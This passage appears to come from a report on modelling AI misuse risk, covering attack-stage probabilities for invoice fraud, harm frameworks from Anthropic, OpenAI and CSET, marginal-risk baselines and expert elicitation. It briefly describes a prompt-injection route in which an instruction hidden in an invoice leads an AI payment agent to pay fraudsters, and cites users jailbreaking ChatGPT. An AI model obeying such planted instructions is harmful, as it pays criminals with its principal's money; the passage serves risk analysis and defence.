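The stage that takes attackers the most time or money may not be the one where they are most likely to fail. The invoice fraudsters might spend most of their working hours looking for targets, although approval is the stage they are least likely to get through once they reach it. A tool that finds targets faster would let them try more often without making any one attempt likelier to work. Rodriguez and colleagues' bottlenecks therefore mainly indicate where AI would allow more attacks, or attacks by people who previously lacked the resources. To estimate how many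 of those attacks would succeed, an analyst also needs the failure rate at each stage.

### Stages that depend on each other

The formula gives the right answer only if each number is conditional on the earlier stages, and it is easy to ask an expert for an unconditional number by mistake. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. At careless companies, the message convinces 80 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of such payments would get through approval. At careful companies, the figures are 20 and 2 per cent. The averages are 50 and 10 per cent, the same as in the invoice case, but multiplying them gives the wrong probability, 0.05, for the two stages together.

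The correct figure is 0.074, because most of the attempts that get past the message stage are at careless companies, where approval is also easier. An expert who considered only those attempts would put the chance of approval at about 0.15. The group's overall chance of success would then be about 0.03, which is 50% higher than the original estimate.

Murray and colleagues ask their experts to condition their estimate for each stage only on the stage before it. This is enough if nobody can reach a stage without completing all the earlier ones. It is an approximation when the stages are ATT&CK tactics, because those have no fixed order.

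AI makes the problem harder because a better model tends to be better at many things at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model which is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If a new tool raised the group's chances by a fifth at every stage, its overall success would slightly more than double, and an analyst who varied one stage at a time would miss this. Estimating every such connection takes a lot of work, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this assumption by tying the estimates for different stages to the same measures of AI ability.

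### Routes that are missing from the tree

Leaving out a route entirely can cause a larger error. Suppose the company starts using an AI agent to process its invoices and lets it make small payments without human approval. The group could then hide an instruction in the invoice and hope the agent obeys it, instead of having to convince an employee and get past a manager. This route replaces two of the four stages with a new one.

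Suppose the new route has a 0.06 chance of producing a payment, compared with 0.05 for the old route of message and approval. If the group can try both, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.05 + 0.06 − (0.05 × 0.06) = 0.107. The chances of finding a target and transferring the money are still 0.8 and 0.5, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.107 × 0.5, or about 0.043. The group's chance of success has more than doubled, although none of the original four numbers has changed. A test of how well models write fraudulent emails would not have detected this increase.

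Defenders also change the pathway. If convincing fake messages became common, more companies would phone their suppliers before paying, and fraudulent payments would be harder to get approved. Most risk models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence at a single moment. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could include these reactions, but only by adding more quantities to estimate. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often, but participants in the expert workshop behind their paper doubted that the field has the resources to do this.

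The workshop also concluded that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only some of the possible routes to harm. A lower bound can still help a company compare defences. For example, phone checks may be the best option in every version of the model. But it is poor evidence that a system is safe to release, because the missing routes could account for most of the risk.

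### Looking for the missing routes

Developers can also look for missing routes in the workshops and tabletop exercises they hold with outside specialists. Outside knowledge helped Murray and colleagues extend Rodriguez and colleagues' list of seven types of attack. Some of the seven are only steps in a longer sequence (phishing, for example, gets an attacker in but doesn't complete a theft). After consulting cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues added whole attacks such as ransomware, business email compromise and the sabotage of industrial equipment.

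To cut the list to a manageable size, they favoured attacks that were already common and dropped combinations that looked unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. These rules are sensible for choosing scenarios from the past, but a more capable model may make possible the combinations that are unrealistic today. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* similarly left out the discovery of flaws in cryptographic protocols because it was beyond AI's abilities at the time. An analyst who makes such exclusions needs to record the reason for each and review it when new models come out.

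Security teams also look for attack routes by staging attacks on systems. In adversary emulation, they copy the known methods of a particular group, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding the help that AI could give that group at each stage. This tests defences against known routes. Red teams, as Ee and colleagues use the term, try to think like an attacker without following a set script, which gives them a better chance of finding new routes. Some developers also pay outsiders to report weaknesses, as Zhang notes. None of these exercises can show that every route has been found, and according to Jackson and colleagues, nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

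The gaps are harder to find for biological and chemical weapons. Jackson and colleagues note that these fields have no equivalent of ATT&CK, and public frameworks name the stages only in broad terms. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, mentions specialised technical knowledge, the identification of novel agents and methods of production. A more detailed public account could help an attacker, but without one, outside readers cannot check whether a developer has overlooked a route or put the bottleneck at the wrong stage. They have to rely on the specialists the developer chose to consult.

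## Describing the harm and deciding which harms count

The invoice fraud pathway ends when the group has money it can spend, but the harm to the company is only starting. The company might recover its $50,000 from the bank within a week, or it might miss payroll and close. A developer deciding which kinds of misuse to guard against most heavily has to compare the damage as well as the pathways to it.

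### What a harm model records

A harm model should describe the damage, its causes and its victims. It should also record whether anyone can undo the harm and how much of it is due to the technology.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal (effects on communities, institutions and shared systems) and individual autonomy (effects on people's freedom to make their own decisions). Within each dimension, the company considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration, causality, the populations affected, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation.

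That list has no separate entries for severity and reversibility, although Anthropic says its response depends partly on severity. It should have both, because a scam that takes a dollar each from a million people reaches as many victims as an epidemic that kills a million, but does far less harm to each victim, and a bank can return the money. Anthropic does include both factors in the constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave.

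The constitution also helps separate causality from technology contribution, which the 2025 post leaves undefined. One question is whether Claude caused the harm directly or helped a person who did. Another is whether its help added anything beyond freely available information.

The table below applies these headings to the invoice fraud and to a small group's deliberate release of a contagious pathogen. The entries are illustrative judgements.

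| | Invoice fraud | Release of a contagious pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Economic; psychological for the employee who approved the payment | Physical first, then all the others, including autonomy if governments restrict movement |
| Likelihood | High: criminals already do this | Very low in any one year, and hard to estimate |
| Severity and scale | Tens of thousands of dollars per company, across many companies | Thousands to millions of deaths |
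| Affected populations | Mostly firms with weak payment checks | Potentially everyone, with the old and the sick at greatest risk |
| Duration and reversibility | Weeks or months; the bank may recover the money | Years; the deaths are permanent |
| Causality | The group deceives an employee; the model drafts the message | The group does months of laboratory work; the model advises |
| Technology contribution | Small for one message, larger if AI lets the group send thousands | Large only if the model gets the group past a stage where it would have failed |
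| Feasibility of mitigation | Good: phone checks, payment recalls, account bans | Poor once the pathogen is spreading |

Multiplying likelihood by damage doesn't settle whether fraud or a biological attack deserves more attention. Suppose a model leads to 10,000 extra frauds a year at $50,000 each, or $500 million in losses. Suppose it also adds a one in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that causes an outbreak and kills a million people, or ten expected deaths a year. If a government would pay $10 million to prevent one death, the outbreak counts as $100 million a year and fraud is the larger problem. If the added chance is one in 1,000, the outbreak counts as $10 billion a year, twenty times as much as the fraud. With so few biological attacks on record, experts could reasonably defend either probability.

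Anthropic uses its Unified Harm Framework instead of a sum of this kind. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the framework as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. Staff can therefore consider harms that are hard to count, but outsiders can't use the framework to predict how the company will respond to a given harm.

Its published examples show the kind of decision it informs. When Claude models became able to operate a computer, Anthropic considered the software they might use, including banking platforms, where they could facilitate fraud, and communication tools, where they could help with phishing or influence operations. It responded with stricter enforcement thresholds and a monitoring method that uses conversation summaries to detect misuse. The other example concerns refusals, which would all appear harmless in a harm model that left out the people they fail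 to help. Anthropic reports that it cut unnecessary refusals by 45 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly by encouraging safe, helpful answers to ambiguous requests.

### How AI has caused harm so far

Anthropic's dimensions describe the damage but not how it comes about. Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addressed that question in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The paper uses the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses.

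CSET had already annotated more than 200 of these incidents. For each one, its researchers traced a "chain of harm", the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the damage, and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in these chains. The annotated incidents were not a random sample, so she then checked the six mechanisms against 200 drawn at random.

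| Mechanism | How the harm arises | A recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm with the system against its developer's intentions | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards |
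| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19 per cent of beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule bad output | Reviewers accepted false accusations of cheating in an English test |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended in a setting it doesn't suit | Starbucks scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

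The first three mechanisms are intentional and the other three are not. In the random sample of 200 incidents, most were unintentional, and AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one to do harm. This matters for prevention because a developer can restrict misuse of its own model but has no influence over someone who builds a harmful one.

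The English test shows how a safeguard can fail without an attacker. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the exam for somebody else, and two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. The reviewers ruled more than half of those results invalid and called the rest questionable, and the UK government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their decisions. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software's output too much and used it as the starting point for their own judgements.

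She concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with the capabilities of models, citing the number of cases that involve simple, single-purpose systems such as the Arkansas algorithm. She didn't calculate a correlation, which would require measuring the capability of every system involved, and outsiders often can't tell which model a system used. It would also require knowing how widely people use each kind of system, because simple algorithms that make decisions about millions of people will produce many incidents even if each decision carries little risk. The cases show that a weak system can do serious damage, but they can't show how much danger a much stronger one would add.

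The database relies on journalists, who favour striking stories, so Hoffmann thinks it probably undercounts integration harms. She also mentions harms that never appear as separate incidents, such as the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

### How a harm gets into a safety framework

Few of these recorded harms would qualify for a frontier safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for one. The model must add risk beyond that posed by existing tools such as search engines. The damage must be severe and large-scale, which the Forum takes to mean serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in losses. There must be a credible pathway to that damage, even if the event is unlikely. Finally, the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible, leaving developers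 little time to react. The Forum finds growing agreement on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar test, which draws partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI makes an area of capability a "tracked category", which means that it tests models for the capability and prepares safeguards in advance, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

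- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost using tools from before frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
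- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Biological weapons meet all five criteria. OpenAI divides the pathway into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and tests whether models supply critical information at each stage. It warns that a novel agent could kill millions. Biological weapons meet the "net new" criterion less obviously, since states developed them long before AI, but the criterion allows for new actors, and OpenAI's lower threshold concerns novices who could not have made a known agent with the tools of 2021. An epidemic takes months to spread, so it qualifies more easily as irremediable than as instantaneous.

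Fraud has a plausible pathway, and evaluators can measure parts of it, but it would have difficulty meeting the severity criterion. At $50,000 each, two million invoice frauds would be needed to cause $100 billion of damage. Fraud is also an old crime, although software that defrauded millions of companies at almost no cost might count as net new because of its scale. It is unclear whether fraud meets the last criterion, because each victim suffers the loss immediately, but the total builds up over months, during which banks and companies can tighten their checks. Emptying accounts by breaking into a bank's systems is different, and OpenAI would assess the skills needed for that under cybersecurity.

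Whether persuasion counts as a severe harm depends on how severity is defined. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It didn't explain which criteria persuasion failed to meet. A campaign that swings an election may kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost, so a definition based on deaths, injuries and economic damage largely excludes it. Under Anthropic's dimensions of harm, the same campaign would count as both a societal harm and a harm to individual autonomy. The harm is also hard to measure, because a researcher can test whether a chatbot changes a volunteer's mind but can't easily show that it changed a national election result.

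OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to other measures, including limits on political campaigning, investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. An October 2026 revision of the Model Spec made human agency one of its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

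OpenAI includes persuasion in its lists of risks or leaves it out depending on the purpose of the list. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes "harmful manipulation" among its systemic risks and covers influence operations and election interference. The framework also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not set capability tiers for it, though it has for the other risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

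A very severe harm can also fail the test if a company can't measure it well enough. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories" because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and plans to work with US officials on the threat model.

The five criteria may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to designate Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

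### Whether catastrophes should come first

The first argument for a narrow list is that the measures attached to it are burdensome. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that applied this rule to every model that could help write a fraudulent email would have to stop development altogether. Anthropic makes a related argument in a policy proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government. The proposal would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. Anthropic presents these duties as compatible with continued innovation.

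The argument is stronger because catastrophic harms are harder to reverse. A company that loses money to a fake invoice can start phoning its suppliers, and other companies can learn from its mistake. After the release of a contagious pathogen, thousands of people could die while others learn how to respond. The Forum adds that governments around the world generally recognise catastrophic risks, whereas views of other AI harms may depend on culture.

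Hoffmann objects to concentrating on the most advanced systems because this overlooks careless design and use of simpler ones. She thinks the context in which people use a system and the way they govern it are better guides to its dangers than its capability. The remedies also differ. In Arkansas, neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A test for dangerous capabilities would not have found them either, but a complaints procedure with human review might have. For integration harms, Hoffmann recommends that organisations assess a system's likely effects before deploying it and consult the people it will affect. She also wants governments to require incident reporting.

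Defenders of the narrow list can answer that other policies cover the other harms. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many risks below its threshold, and Anthropic presents its harm framework as a complement to its catastrophe policy. Past incidents are also a poor guide to harms that have never happened, and OpenAI argues that such harms may need significant safeguards before any are on record. In addition, the developer of a general-purpose model can do little about an employer's scheduling software.

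However, the other policies may carry weaker commitments. After OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, no persuasion test result could trigger that framework's ban on releasing a model without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's harm framework has no published level of harm at which a stronger response becomes compulsory. If the developers of frontier models can't prevent the failures in Hoffmann's cases, rules are needed for the agencies, employers and suppliers that can.

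Much of the dispute therefore comes from people making claims about different organisations. A company can reasonably keep its framework narrow, provided that legislators don't rely on such frameworks alone to address harm from AI in general. The harder cases are harms that come from frontier models and accumulate, such as fraud. A developer could promise to tighten its account checks if criminals using its model stole more than a stated amount in a year. To know whether the model had increased the thefts, the developer would also need to estimate how much those criminals would have stolen without it.

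## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

When criminals use an AI model to steal, the harm it adds is the amount they steal minus what they would have stolen without it. The same calculation, made in advance, gives the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to the baseline that would exist without it. Nobody can observe the same criminals over the same period both with and without the model, so at least one of the two amounts is always an estimate.

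### Marginal risk in six steps

In early 2024, governments were working out how to regulate open-weight models, and researchers disagreed about how dangerous such models were. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced much of the disagreement to analysts examining different parts of the problem. They ask how much risk open-weight models add compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point, and they divide the assessment into six steps:

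1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and which actors with which resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk, given that starting point.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
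6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step can change the answer for the invoice fraud. If a company's email filter catches fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes better ones adds little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. For instance, Gopal and colleagues found in 2023 that an open-weight model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. Because of such gaps, none of the six studies shows on its own that open-weight models increase the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

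Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long had tools for finding vulnerabilities, the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and defenders could run the same models on their own code. Image editors had also existed for decades, but people could now adapt an open-weight model to depict a particular person, share it with unskilled users, and run it on a laptop.

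The judgement about vulnerabilities applies to the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

The six steps leave out the benefits of releasing a model, and they cover only risks somebody has already thought of. They also produce a description, which may not be enough to compare risks.

### Expected yearly harm

To put a number on marginal risk, an analyst first needs a way to calculate total risk. Murray and colleagues, whose nine cyber scenarios use the stages described earlier, build each scenario from four factors:

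$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times a \times p \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of actors, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the loss from each success. The chance $p$ is the product of the stage probabilities.

Suppose 200 groups each attempt the invoice fraud ten times a year, for a total of 2,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.02 and a loss of $50,000 per success, companies lose $2 million a year. If AI raises the chance that the message convinces the recipient from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall success rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, and annual losses rise to $3.6 million. AI might also save the groups enough time to double their attempts.

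| What AI changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Yearly loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 0.02 | $2m | – |
| Better messages | 2,000 | 0.036 | $3.6m | $1.6m |
| More attempts | 4,000 | 0.02 | $4m | $2m |
| Both | 4,000 | 0.036 | $7.2m | $5.2m |

Better messages alone add $1.6 million and more attempts alone add $2 million, but together they add $5.2 million, because the extra attempts also use the better messages. An evaluator who tested only the quality of the messages would find less than a third of the added harm.

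Because the factors multiply, there is no obvious way to divide the $5.2 million between them. Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Better messages multiply the loss by 1.8 and extra attempts multiply it by 2, so their shares are log 1.8 / log 3.6 and log 2 / log 3.6, or about 46 and 54 per cent.

The calculation also depends on who makes the extra attempts. If they come from 200 new groups of beginners who succeed half as often as the existing groups, the total is $5.4 million instead of $7.2 million. If companies respond with phone checks that halve the chance of approval, the $7.2 million falls to $3.6 million. Murray and colleagues leave defenders' reactions out of their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

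They also assume that every attacker can use the model's full abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. They suggest that later versions could include the chance that an attacker gets this access. If only a quarter of the fraud groups got it, AI would add $1.3 million.

### Choosing a baseline

The $1.6 million for better messages is measured against a world without AI. Other comparisons are possible, and the choice can affect the estimate more than anything the evaluators measure. In the table below, a new model raises the message stage to 0.9 and the number of attempts stays at 2,000, so the losses with the model are always $3.6 million. The other figures are invented.

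| Baseline | What the groups have without the new model | Message stage | Yearly loss | New model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Whatever such groups typically used before AI | 0.5 | $2m | $1.6m |
| Web search | A search engine and the time to use it well | 0.55 | $2.2m | $1.4m |
| Fixed past year | The best tools of 2023, including early chatbots | 0.6 | $2.4m | $1.2m |
| Models already released | The best model available the day before | 0.85 | $3.4m | $0.2m |

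Measuring risk against a baseline with no AI captures everything AI has contributed. Murray and colleagues used this baseline, drawing on crime statistics from the years before attackers widely used AI. But those statistics are getting old, and crime also changes for other reasons, so an analyst may attribute changes to AI that would have happened anyway.

Web search is a convenient baseline for experiments, because one group of participants can use a search engine while another uses the model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. Sceptics go further and argue that a terrorist could eventually do anything with Google Scholar that they could do with a language model. A forum post, *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism*, replies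 that it is better to measure capability by the time, money and effort an attack takes than to treat it as something an attacker either has or lacks. For example, a fraudster with a search engine might need a week to write a message as good as one a model writes in a minute. The model would not make each message more likely to succeed, but it would let the fraudster send more of them, and a trial without a time limit would miss that effect.

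Developers have used different baselines for biological risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with the research and tools publicly available at the time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Without a stated baseline, a reader told that a model adds "little" risk can't tell whether it is harmless or just similar to other recent models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that biosecurity has few standard tests for comparing a new tool with older technology.

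### When the baseline moves

If a model's added risk is measured against models already released, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it adds less than 25 per cent to fraud losses, compared with the best model already available. If eight models in a row each add 10 per cent, all eight pass, but losses grow from $2 million to $4.3 million because the increases compound to about 114 per cent. The third model would have failed if it had been measured against the world before the first release, because losses would have risen by 33 per cent.

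Competition speeds up the growth in total risk. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by 10 per cent, and calls the result a recipe for an incremental race to the bottom.

A fixed baseline year avoids what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost", but the Forum thinks it may be too inflexible to last. By 2030, a comparison with 2021 would attribute almost everything that had changed in nine years to each new model, and every capable model might fail. Testing people under the conditions of 2021 is also hard, because that year's search engines no longer exist in the same form.

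A developer has to ask whether holding back a model would prevent any harm, and it can use the moving baseline to answer this. If criminals can already download an equally good model, holding back another may achieve little. Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but report that some companies' frameworks now let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

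Two companies can both use this argument even when their models together increase the risk. Suppose either model alone would raise fraud losses from $2 million to $3.6 million, and having both available would raise them no further. The later company can correctly say that its release makes no difference, and the earlier company can then say the same about withdrawing its own model. But if both withdrew their models, fraud losses would be $1.6 million lower. The argument is stronger when the first model has open weights, because then nobody can withdraw it.

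A developer can avoid much of this by publishing both how much the risk has changed since a fixed year and how much the new model would change it compared with models already available. Governments and potential victims can use the first figure to judge how much more protection they need. The second shows the effect of the developer's decision. If the developer publishes only the second, readers can't see how much the total risk has grown.

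### Getting probabilities from test scores

Some of the SaferAI researchers behind the nine scenarios ran a pilot study that tried to derive one of the formula's numbers from a benchmark (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). In the study's scenario, a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing to break into an S&P 500 company. The study concerns the stage of the attack in which the group must develop and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25 per cent chance of success at this stage without AI.

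The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises, which had taken those teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, the cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the group's chance of success with the model's help. They then saw each other's answers, discussed them and estimated again.

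They put the chance at 30–35 per cent with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65 per cent with a model that had mastered the benchmark. If nothing else changed, a rise from 25 to 65 per cent would multiply the expected loss by 2.6.

The upper range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the hardest exercises would help them a lot. The other thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated exercise, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a language model. On the fourth exercise, the final estimates that the researchers kept were 55, 60 and 60 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent from both experts in the second.

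Discussion seems to have widened this gap. Between their first and final estimates, the same experts' average rose from about 52 to 58 per cent in one group and fell from about 34 to 33 per cent in the other. Some of the agreement within each group may therefore reflect who happened to be in it. Only seven experts answered every question, and they had 15 minutes for each exercise. Murray and colleagues discarded answers from two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

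The participants also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the exercise every time or only once. Several had assumed different answers. The researchers think more hacking exercises wouldn't fix this. They recommend more detailed scenarios and tests closer to the real task, including trials that compare people with and without a model.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

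The later study by Murray and colleagues extends the method to whole attacks. It uses Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to find. For each factor and each level of AI ability, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer then randomly draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times for all the experts gives a spread of possible yearly losses.

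The procedure takes experts weeks or months. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where the simulated experts mentioned AI's ability to personalise emails and research targets. A model that solved every task in both benchmarks would increase the losses much further. The results don't suggest that AI consistently helps amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse, and no single factor accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios.

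Human experts estimated only one of the scenarios that Claude did. For that scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times Claude's. Claude's figures for the other scenarios may well be too low for the same reason.

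The two scenarios in which losses fell, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show how the method can go wrong. The simulated experts thought that existing AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which is enough to lower the average. For quantities such as losses, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

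$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose an attack most likely costs $50,000 but could cost anything from $10,000 to $1 million. The average is about $202,000. If an estimator keeps the $50,000 but narrows the range to $30,000–$70,000, the average drops to $50,000. The expected loss has fallen by three-quarters even though nobody thinks a typical attack has become cheaper.

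The human experts had difficulties too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a factor AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

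### From biology tests to the risk of an attack

AI companies regularly test whether their models have dangerous biological skills, but the results don't show how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a way to estimate that increase from test results. His method combines historical cases, experts' estimates and reference class forecasting, which starts from how often broadly similar events have happened. It begins with a change in what people can do, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates capable of a dangerous task.

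Invented figures can illustrate how to estimate the risk AI adds. Suppose five million people have the relevant education, and each year one in a million of them, or five people, sets out to cause a deadly outbreak. If AI makes an additional 10 per cent of them capable of producing the pathogen, it adds one capable attacker every two years. If such an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of completing the remaining stages, AI adds a one in 100 chance of an outbreak each year. If only one person in ten million sets out to do this each year, the added chance is one in 1,000.

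Evaluators can measure the 10 per cent figure, at least roughly, by testing people with and without the model. But the risk estimate depends just as much on how many people want to cause an outbreak, which no laboratory trial can measure. A better biology test would therefore leave much of the uncertainty unresolved.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Forecasters of catastrophes can seldom check their predictions against outcomes and correct their models, as forecasters of fraud can by looking at companies' losses the following year. Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in the past 50 years. Even if the yearly chance were 6 per cent, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no attacks in that time. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of several per cent, and also with one in 100,000. An expert who chooses a number in between is relying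 mostly on judgement, and it may take years to find out whether that judgement was good.

Even for common crimes, the records are incomplete. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often conceal successful attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found widely differing published statistics for the same quantity. For some kinds of loss, a few enormous attacks are also likely to cause much of the damage, and experts find it hard to account for those when they estimate an average. A government may care less about the average than about the chance that losses exceed $1 billion, which the formula doesn't give by itself.

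Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. Suppose each of the four factors in the fraud case could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and a reasonable range for the product is a factor of nine either way. The $7.2 million could then be anything from $0.8 million to $65 million. Reporting it as $7.2 million, or worse, as $7,214,000, would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

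The ratio of two estimates is often more reliable than either estimate. If the average fraud costs $150,000 instead of $50,000, the losses with and without AI both triple, so losses with AI are still 3.6 times those without it. Murray and colleagues therefore report their results relative to the baseline. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help people compare risks and set priorities. The ratio is less useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because that depends on how much money the safeguard saves.

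### Whether a number should decide a release

In draft guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed that developers set a limit on acceptable risk, estimate each model's risk and release the model only if the estimate is below the limit. Schuett, Williams and colleagues objected, in comments from the research centre GovAI (*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), that these estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release. They would use a risk threshold, stated as the probability and severity of harm, mainly to help set a capability threshold. The developer would then test whether the model reaches the capability threshold, which it can do more reliably than it can estimate risk. A risk estimate could still inform the release decision, but would not settle it.

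The fraud case shows how a threshold for harm can be converted into a threshold for a model's capability. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most $1 million a year to the original $2 million loss. With 2,000 attempts at $50,000 each and the other stages unchanged, the yearly loss is $4 million multiplied by the chance that a message convinces its target. The loss reaches the $3 million limit when that chance is 75 per cent. The developer can measure how often people believe the model's messages and stop if they do so more than 75 per cent of the time.

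This is easier than estimating national fraud losses before each release, and the developer can agree the threshold in advance, when there is less commercial pressure to find a reassuring answer. But the threshold still depends on an earlier estimate, and 75 per cent is only correct if the number of attempts stays the same. If the model doubles the attempts, losses reach $4 million with no improvement in the messages, so a model could pass the test and still lead to losses above the government's limit.

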